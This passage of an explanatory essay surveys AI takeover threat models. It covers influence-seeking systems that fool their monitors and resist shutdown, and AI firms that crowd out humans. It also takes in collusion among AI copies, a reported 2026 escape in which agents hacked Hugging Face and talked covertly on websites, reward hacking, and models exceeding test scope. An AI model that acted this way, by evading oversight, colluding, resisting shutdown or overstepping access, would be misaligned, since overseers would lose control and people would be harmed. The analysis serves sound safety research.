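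Influence-seeking behavior would also be difficult to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Monitoring works only while the monitor is more sophisticated than the system it monitors. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the monitors have to be AI too, and they are subject to the same training pressure.

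At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company steals money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when people try to shut it down. People generally understand the danger, but removing it is expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to accept the expense.

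Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. Until then, people would probably replace a system that misbehaved. But once society is that dependent, a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could leave nobody able to replace failing systems, and influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from seizing what they can. As some of them stop cooperating, the crisis gets worse and others follow, much as depositors in a bank run all withdraw their money at once without having conspired. Other systems would fail because conditions no longer resembled their training, and frightened people would cause further failures.

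This could also happen quietly. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignore an order, and that their orders to respond are ignored too.

The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* mostly describes gradual disempowerment, but the second half describes a full takeover, by many AI systems rather than one. Some readers took his account for a gentle alternative to a robot uprising because he wrote about influence and whimpers. In a comment under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that any effective army by then would be robotic, so AI systems that took control would have military force that humanity could not overcome.

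### The production web

Before co-writing the story of the robots and the solar panels, Critch imagined another economy that stops needing people. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), technology companies sell an AI assistant that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

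The most automated firms make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together they supply materials, construction, electricity and robots, until they can operate without buying from anyone else. Critch calls these firms the production web. Human banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it very hard to argue in court that anyone has suffered harm.

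By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with the steps rearranged. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step, and even if someone disturbs it.

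His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member to stay behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, commented as tkgilbert that the roles in such a process, like producer and consumer in a market, explain more than any particular firm's choices.

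In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because if a government fixes or closes one company, a less careful rival can take its customers. Critch therefore recommends giving every AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside, as well as reducing the competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate. He thinks people arguably need both kinds of remedy.

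But the story doesn't explain why a company's AI would let the shareholders starve if it did what they wanted. It could compete as hard as its rivals and still pay out its profits, which the shareholders could spend on food and water. An economy that productive could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of its output. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business results, so at least part of the problem is ordinary misalignment.

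A defender of the story can answer that competition would make the misalignment worse. Suppose each board regularly checks the decisions of its AI chief executive. The checks slow the company down, so one board drops them, and its rivals feel they have to do the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies kept the checks, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind. Oversight could plausibly weaken this way, but competition is a less convincing explanation of why the companies would stop feeding their owners, since feeding them would cost so little.

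#### Does it count as a takeover?

The production web is hard to classify as a takeover because no company in the story wants to rule the world. But Bostrom's factory AI takes over even though ruling the world is not its final goal. The production web would also be a takeover if its companies sought control as a means to more production.

In the slow versions, the AI systems get most of their power because people hand over work and buy the products, which is gradual disempowerment. But these versions may also involve force, because the companies defend their factories, and in one version governments can't shut them down without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them.

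Critch's fast version is easier to classify. It is a takeover because the automated organisations in it are clearly acting to control people, even though their only goals are production and trade. They trade in a new digital currency and spread through the economy in months. They run anonymous news sites that leak true information to weaken other companies' bargaining positions. They give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to accept a deal on nuclear weapons.

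The best way to tell whether AI systems have taken over is to see what happens when people try to stop them. If the systems resist with force, bribes or manipulation, it is a takeover. If they would obey an order to shut down, but nobody dares to give it because the food supply depends on them, people have lost control even though no system seized it. A working off switch would prevent the first outcome, but people would need another way to feed themselves to prevent the second.

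### Would separate AIs act together?

A sudden takeover by many systems requires them to act together, or at least at the same time. One reason to expect this is that they may have a lot in common. Thousands of agents can be copies of one model, and different models can come from similar training. If a model is trained in a way that makes it prioritize its score over honest work, its copies will have the same tendency. Whatever leads one copy to misbehave will probably affect the rest in the same way, so they could all misbehave at once without communicating.

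The AI systems could also bargain with each other. In Critch's fast story, three organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and each factory builds five more a day. One organisation gets ahead, but to avoid a conflict the three divide the planet, and the space above it, into sectors. Each then fortifies its sector in case the others attack.

The researcher Wei Dai suggested in another comment on Christiano's post that AI systems might go further and merge, by combining their goals and becoming copies of each other. The people in a human company can't do this, so the company has to spend a lot of effort getting them to work together. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, but others would allow mergers in order to get ahead. One AI could end up running a country's whole economy, gain a decisive strategic advantage and turn on humanity. If Dai is right, a world of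 many AI systems might only be a stage on the way to a traditional takeover by a single AI.

But AI systems also have reasons to oppose each other. One may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, or one may defend a network that another attacks. They don't share an interest just because they are all software. An AI that wants resources for its own goal has to compete with every other AI that wants them, and those AIs may be more dangerous competitors than people.

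Any member of a plot could also report the others, perhaps in exchange for a reward. Suppose 100 systems are plotting, and each has a 2% chance of telling someone. If they decide independently, the plot has about a 13% chance of staying secret. If they are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is 98%. A hundred copies may therefore keep a secret about as well as one system, while systems with different training are more likely to report each other.

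Developers could use this by having differently trained systems monitor each other, which would be more useful than having a model monitored by its own copies. Christiano's point about monitors still applies, however, since a separately trained monitor may also be seeking influence and might prefer a share of the gains to a reward for reporting the other system.

Rivalry between AI systems would make a joint takeover less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people. The three organisations in Critch's story prepare for war with each other, and humanity still runs out of water. Competition also drives the production web. Evidence that AI systems distrust each other would therefore be a reason to worry less about a sudden takeover, but not about a slow one.

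Some 2026 work on these risks has treated groups of AI systems as a separate problem. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that making each model behave well on its own isn't enough, because once agents collaborate, safety will depend on the world they share. Australia's industry department funded *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that follows up earlier work on how to analyse such risks. But an attack by real agents is what changed the debate.

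### What people concluded from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI let three outside researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". It also reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, but that cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

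The incident is evidence that separate agents can act together against their developer's wishes, since OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. But the agents all came from one company, and many were stuck on the same kind of test and were trying to get round it in the same way. The incident is much weaker evidence on whether agents from rival companies, with opposing tasks, would join forces. If the agents in a larger version of the incident acted as one, it would look more like a traditional takeover by one system than a takeover by many, though the conflicts suggest something in between.

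The psychologist Michael Morris suggests in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. If the comparison holds, agents could be loyal to their own group and hostile to others, as people often are, and one group's success wouldn't mean that all AI had united.

#### Amodei's warning about swarms

The most prominent warning came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). He worried that in six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent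 botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

Amodei promised to give outside safety evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, largely agreed and promised the same within hours. By late September, CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026) was describing collaboration between agents as central to warnings about AI's danger to humanity.

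Security experts disagreed about the forecast. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said he thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

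Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, called an AI swarm's need for models and a lot of computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices for almost nothing. If a swarm of AI agents uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model can notice and cut it off, and if it uses a freely downloadable one, someone still has to pay for the computers.

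This is a good objection to a swarm that spreads through home computers, but it is weaker against one that hides inside an AI company, which already has the models and the computers to run them. A swarm there could also try to become more capable by recruiting the company's newer models as they arrived, without having to spread across the internet.

Even if Amodei's forecast came true, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would fall short of the trillion dollars that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, and far short of permanent disempowerment. To take over, the swarm would also have to keep its computers while people tried to take them back, and then gain power over things people can't do without. The forecast makes the beginning of such a takeover easier to imagine, but it doesn't cover these later steps.

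#### Newport's answer

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the incident showed that OpenAI had been reckless. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that OpenAI took a common technology, which millions of programmers use with few problems, then added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many agents at once into a poorly contained environment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway and hoping that one of them avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport was responding to Anthropic employees who had warned of human extinction, not to Amodei, but his argument is relevant to both.

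He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind if the companies carry on as they are, but not extinction. In his view, they have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many technical innovations away from it. He thinks their belief that they are racing towards it makes them careless.

The charge of recklessness has some support. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards to see how well they could hack. One of Newport's readers replied that companies have to test agents this way because criminals and hostile states will use them regardless. That is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't excuse weak containment.

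Still, carelessness better explains why the agents had the opportunity than why they formed a group and made sacrifices for it, which nobody had asked them to do. Franzen reports that OpenAI's agents had earlier used a German programmers' wiki to communicate without permission, and that researchers have since found at least ten more websites where they did so. All of this happened at one company, so it could reflect that company's habits as well as a general tendency of capable agents.

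Newport's doubts about superintelligence apply most strongly to the traditional takeover scenario. A takeover by many systems would require less capability from each one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without being superintelligent. But the sudden breakdown Christiano describes would require systems that can outthink their human and automated monitors, so Newport's doubts would be a strong objection to it if AI progress stalled. Amodei, however, thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026.

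Newport and Amodei also differ on something developers can observe. If the problem was recklessness, agents with proper barriers and active safeguards should stop forming groups their developers never asked for. If more capable agents keep forming such groups anyway, the better engineering Newport wants won't be enough.

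## Accidents: whether a failing AI would pursue a goal at all

A takeover by one or more AI systems requires AI that keeps working towards something its developers didn't want. But AI could also fail without working towards anything in particular. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that is running a nuclear power station, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have.

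### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of that team, had proposed the idea in 2023. He noticed that the usual argument for a takeover assumes an AI that is both very intelligent and very coherent, meaning that everything it does serves one consistent set of goals. Humans are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they sabotage their own plans and change their minds about what they want. He suspected AI would be similar. His *hot mess theory* holds that the more intelligent something is, the less coherently it tends to behave.

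He tested the theory by surveying scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 things, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell them what he expected to find. Within each category, the more intelligent things tended to rank as less coherent.

This is weak evidence because the group was small and its members disagreed widely about what counted as coherent. People may also see less coherence in behaviour they don't understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because its reasons are harder to work out. Sohl-Dickstein raised this problem himself, and also pointed out that an AI could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. If its abilities grow tenfold and it wastes half of them, it still gets five times as much done.

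### Measuring inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure the behaviour of AI models instead of asking people about it. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and compared its answers with the correct answer and with each other. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. *Variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Together they make up the total error:

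error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts, calculated as variance divided by error. For a set of questions, the team divided the total variance by the total error. The score ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when it has no consistent mistake and its answers scatter around the right one.

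Suppose a town uses AI to add a chemical to its water, and each batch needs 100 grams. An older model adds 106 grams half the time and 114 grams the other half. Its average dose is 10 grams too high, so bias² is 100. Each dose is 4 grams from the average, so the variance is 16. Then the town buys a newer model.

| | Doses in grams | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
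| Older model | 106 or 114 | 110 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 14% |
| Newer model | 98 or 104 | 101 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The newer model is much better, and its doses also vary less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. A high score therefore describes only the errors that remain, and doesn't mean that a model fails often or behaves erratically.

### What the experiments found

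The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models' tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software problems, and answering questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For software, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

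These were leading models in the summer of 2025, but companies have since built far more capable ones, so the results are more useful as evidence of trends than as a description of current AI.

The clearest trend was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models spend longer on harder questions, which could explain some of this, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially less consistent with each other than the shorter ones were, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because whatever makes a model's answers inconsistent might also make it reason for longer. The team suggests that small random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them, but it didn't test this explanation.

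One set of safety questions was open-ended, with no correct answer from which to measure bias, so the team measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed plan to avoid being switched off, at least in that model.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but model size had a mixed effect on how consistent those errors were. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though the trend was noisy.

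#### An AI that learns to pursue a goal

Another experiment comes closer to the argument about takeovers. The team trained small models to imitate an *optimiser*, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley by repeatedly stepping downhill. The valley had the form

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A sets the shape of the valley, which was much steeper in some directions than others. During training, the models saw many positions along with the correct next step from each. In the test, they had to find their own way down, starting each step from wherever the last one had left them.

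The larger models came closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably. For a takeover, one would instead expect an AI to become very good at pursuing goals before it had learned the right one.

This test is clever, but it makes learning the right goal unusually easy, because every training example contained a step towards b, the goal the researchers wanted. Nobody can write down what people want from a superintelligent AI as a point like b, and the examples companies use will sometimes lead towards a different goal.

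#### Averaging out mistakes

Inconsistent mistakes are easier to remove than consistent ones. The team had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times, then averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the water example, the newer model could calculate nine independent doses for each batch and add their average. The variance would fall from 9 to 1 and the total error from 10 to 2.

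Averaging several attempts works when the AI can make them all before any of them takes effect. Nobody can run a power station nine times and use the average result, because if one run causes a meltdown, the other eight can't undo it.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced inconsistency slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the rise in inconsistency when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question.

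### Does this reveal anything about dangerous goals?

Critics thought the experiments showed very little about whether a superintelligent AI would try to take over. One objection is that a small bias can matter more than a large variance. Suppose an AI handles 100 million bank payments. It makes random errors of about £1 in either direction and also diverts an average of one penny per payment to its own account. Its error-incoherence is 99.99%, because the penny is tiny compared with the random errors. But the random errors mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around £10,000 one way or the other, while the diverted pennies add up to £1 million.

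The measure also depends on what researchers compare. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so a poker AI would look inconsistent if they compared its bets, but could look very consistent if they compared its winnings. An AI with a dangerous goal might likewise try different methods on different occasions, or behave well whenever it thought someone was measuring it.

The team replied that an AI with a secret goal would count as biased, since it would keep producing an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if researchers measure the relevant outcome while the AI is pursuing the goal. If the AI is waiting for a better opportunity, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, its test results could show only ordinary random mistakes.

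#### Training for long projects

Demand for AI that can manage long projects also gives companies a reason to make it coherent, since a system that forgot a project's purpose halfway through wouldn't be much use. Bensinger and colleagues consider goal-directed behaviour very likely in any superintelligence. On this view, incoherence is a weakness companies are already working hard to remove.

The team replies that companies train AI to make fewer errors, not to make its remaining errors more consistent. They agree that more capable AI will be better at doing what it was trained to do, but they are asking what happens when it fails. If it pursues a different unintended goal each time, it will have trouble carrying out a long plan against people. They also trust measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence, because other trends in machine learning have held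 from small models to much larger ones.

This reply is partly convincing. An AI can make fewer errors without its errors becoming more consistent, and copies of an AI with different unintended goals would be less likely to join in one plot. But an AI that can carry on a project for months for its employer could do the same for an unintended goal, if it acquired one. The experiments measure whether different attempts go wrong in the same way, not how well the AI pursues a goal within a single attempt, and a takeover might need only one successful attempt.

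The team also argued that almost no possible language model would pursue a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AI to do so without considerable effort. Critics pointed out that almost none would write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. The team accepted the comparison and said its point was that any such property takes work. Companies are working to make AI pursue goals, so the argument gives little reason to expect them to fail.

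Hägele and colleagues conceded that their blog post was hasty and overstated what the results meant for AI alignment, especially for superintelligence. They also accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency between attempts. Their revised post refers to incoherence in errors and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

#### When the training target is wrong

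Hägele and colleagues state the most important caveat in their paper. They divide bias into two gaps, the first between what the AI does on average and what its training rewarded, and the second between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had clear correct answers.

In the water example, suppose the gauge used in training reads 5 grams too low. A model that learns perfectly will add 105 grams every time. Its variance is zero and its bias² is 25, so its error-incoherence is zero. More capable models would only get closer to 105.

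The team worries that such errors could become the most common kind as AI improves, because better learning removes the other sources of error but not the bad target. They therefore recommend more work on *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. Their concern is similar to that of Christiano, whose argument about takeover begins with AI that learns to fool its graders. Their results are stronger evidence against an AI acquiring a strange goal by chance than against one learning a bad goal that its training rewarded.

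### Misbehaviour that follows a pattern

Reward hacking can spread beyond the task where an AI learns it. Researchers had already found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether learning to cheat could have a similar effect, using a version of o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat the automatic tests on programming tasks. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools and sabotaged oversight more often. Both behaviours became less common in a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat.

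Random mistakes wouldn't explain this pattern well, since the two models moved in opposite directions on both measures. The experiment shows that bad behavior learned in one kind of task can change how a model behaves in others. It doesn't show that the cheating model had one overall goal, let alone that the goal was power.

More recent tests show why inconsistency between attempts may not be very reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 the hacking challenge of finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking and with internet access, which the institute had deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

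A single bad run can be very purposeful, like that of the agent Christiano described in Toronto, whose deceptions all served one task. The formula for error-incoherence still makes the misbehaviour here look mostly like inconsistency. If each run scores 1 when the model went beyond the test and 0 when it didn't, the average is 0.21, so bias² is about 0.04, variance is about 0.17, and error-incoherence is 79%.

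For any behaviour scored this way, the rarer the misbehaviour, the higher the error-incoherence. If Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds in only one run in a thousand, it would have scored 99.9%, however carefully it had planned that run. An AI that occasionally gets distracted can therefore score the same as one that occasionally pursues a harmful goal with great skill.

#### Accidents caused by people

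Some incidents were more accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that believed the testers would have thought its targets were imaginary. The people who set up the tests made the first mistake, and better checks could have prevented all four cases without changing the model.

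Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found no other incident as severe. Measured against that total, the incidents look rarer than they were, because most of the runs may have given the model no chance to attack anything real. Only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. An earlier, narrower search by Anthropic had missed one of the four incidents.

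#### Rare goals and constant ones

An AI that only rarely pursues an unintended goal could still be dangerous. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) asked other researchers whether existential risk comes mainly from AI that has large unintended goals constantly or only very rarely. RohanS was about 90% confident that current models try to strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users want in the vast majority of cases. He was about 80% confident that, if so, this would remain true up to early superintelligence. Together, these figures give about a 72% chance that even early superintelligence would usually behave well. Yet he thought the few remaining cases would create a risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

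Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with that last step. He thought most of the risk came from AI with constant unintended goals, although rare misbehaviour could make people considerably more likely to end up with such AI. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the description of current models would also fit human slaves, who may do what their owners want almost all the time and still want to escape.

AI companies have started to assess the two cases separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. The company thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment that is still undiscovered. It expects little harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

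In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it checked the company's reasoning without running new tests on its models.

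Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, also finds some protection in the weaknesses of current AI. Agents can do many impressive things but can't do them reliably, which makes a sudden takeover difficult. Skorburg expects this protection to be temporary. Companies have strong reasons to make AI reliable, because unreliable AI is less useful and causes accidents. If they succeed before they have corrected its goals, they will remove an obstacle to a takeover.

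### Could an accident be an existential catastrophe?

Inconsistent mistakes tend to happen in different places at different times. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 power stations, each with a 1% chance per year of a serious accident. If the accidents are independent, there should be about ten a year, and the chance of 50 in one year is negligible. Ten would still be terrible, and people would probably stop using the AI long before every station had an accident.

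All 1,000 copies could fail together if they responded to the same event in the same wrong way. But the hot mess experiments suggest that long, difficult tasks mainly produce inconsistent mistakes, so an accident of the kind Hägele and colleagues describe is unlikely to happen everywhere at once unless the separate systems depend on each other.

A single mistake by an AI could do worldwide harm if it released a dangerous virus or launched nuclear weapons. To use invented numbers, suppose AI runs 100,000 risky biology experiments a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic. Over ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 63%. So even a very reliable AI could be dangerous if people used it often enough for work in which one failure could be catastrophic.

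Even such a pandemic might not be an existential catastrophe, since the survivors might rebuild. Someone trying to cause extinction could choose the virus and release sites accordingly, and try again if the first attempt failed. An accident would have to do as much harm by chance. A large accident could also start cascading failures across society, but how bad those became would depend on how fragile society already was.

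On its own, an accident by AI with no stable goal seems much more likely to cause a disaster that people survive than an existential catastrophe. Accidents may matter more as a step towards another kind of catastrophe. If companies rely on AI to check whether its successors are safe, the AI could miss a dangerous flaw because it lost track of a long task, even if it had no goal of its own. The successor might then take over, partly because of the failed check and partly because of its own aims.

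### Making accidents rarer

Ordinary safety engineering can do a lot to prevent such accidents. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, began in a few suburbs of Phoenix with new roads, sunny weather and safety drivers in the cars. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. As Skorburg points out, companies have released AI agents in nearly the opposite way, with very broad abilities and much less reliability.

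Developers could instead restrict an agent to settings where it has a good record and let it do more as the record grows. They could require human approval for anything irreversible, or act on an answer only if several differently trained systems reach it independently.

Companies also have to use the protections they already know about. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies organise their safety work. They also think more research is needed, because today's methods may not control more capable agents.

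They take some comfort that agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Frequent accidents give people plenty of warning, but rare ones may not. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100,000, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem. Once customers run the model a million times a day, the problem will occur about ten times a day.

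## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without anyone seizing it

In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state because it is cheaper or better at the work, and people's influence shrinks as institutions stop needing them. Unlike an accident, this might not include an event that people can notice and investigate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Like the "whimper" in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, this scenario doesn't require a coordinated grab for power or a sudden jump in ability.

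### The six claims

1. Economies, governments and other large systems shape everyone's future. At present they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
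4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be disempowered, perhaps so completely that they can't keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

People exercise *explicit* control when they vote, buy or strike to get something. *Implicit* control needs no such purpose. If a government orders its army to fire on a crowd, the crowd has no vote on the order, but the soldiers may refuse, and a government without soldiers may not last long. Nobody has to plan this check on the government's power. It exists because the government needs soldiers, so replacing them with robots could remove it.

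Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike works because the employer loses money when the staff stay at home. If AI did the work, the staff could still strike, but the employer might not lose money.

Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because every society has had it. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But even the worst relied on people, and a society that couldn't meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, that limit might no longer apply.

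### How people would lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending is near 70% of GDP and labour's share of income is near 60%. Companies therefore have good reason to make what people want, and most people can pay for it because they work. As AI does more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the economy produces more of what those owners want, which might be data centres rather than housing.

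Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how this could happen inside a company. In their scenario, a chief executive in 2030 can pay $10,000 a year for an AI that is 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee. The company stops hiring juniors, which is easier than firing them. Then a recession or a bad quarter provides an excuse for layoffs, and each new AI replaces a higher layer of managers. Eventually, a few companies' boards decide that their chief executives are also holding them back. Drago and Laine admit that this last stage is speculative, and that regulation, unions or cautious managers could slow the whole process.

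If hardly anyone earned a wage, companies could still trade with each other, as they do in Critch's production web. Drago and Laine expect that cafés would close but that sellers of land, energy or robots could do better than ever.

Some of these changes might be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model with two possible patterns. Companies that combine people and AI may reduce their human share gradually. But if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine companies, a small improvement in AI can make the machine companies cheaper and eliminate the human ones. Industries could therefore change suddenly even if society took decades to lose control.

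People now create a culture's stories, songs and arguments, and other people decide which ones to repeat. This limits how harmful a culture can become, since one that ruins its members' lives will eventually lose them. AI could take over much of both roles, and could also provide companionship. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems or keep people watching, whether or not they help anyone live well. This effect is harder to measure than lost wages, and it might be limited if people ignore much of what AI produces.

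States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for its security and administration would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It could also use AI to influence their beliefs, which would make it harder for them to organise.

### Why people might not stop it

People could try to use one system, such as the state, to protect their place in another, such as the economy. Suppose voters win a law requiring banks to employ human loan officers. AI is cheaper, so the banks want the law repealed, and they can spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising against it. If they succeed, they save money that they can spend on opposing the next such law, while the voters lose some of the wages that paid for their own campaign. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure to spread in this way between the economy, culture and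 the state, so that a defence in one is hard to maintain without defences in the others.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, whose model Jedlička discusses, explicitly assume no outside disruption except limited resources. Wars, bans, strikes and financial crises could make that assumption false.

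The objection is strongest early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. But people may not want to resist at that stage if they are getting richer.

### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment *relative* when people's share of power and resources shrinks, though they may still be better off than before. They call it *absolute* when people lose the means to look after themselves.

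Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then increases output tenfold while the population stays the same.

| | Output | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Wages rise, influence falls | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Both fall | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

In the second row, workers earn two-thirds more than before, but their wages buy only a tenth of what the economy makes. Wages fall below their original level only if labour's share drops below 6%. Even in the third row, people might not go hungry, so a fall in wages is not yet absolute disempowerment.

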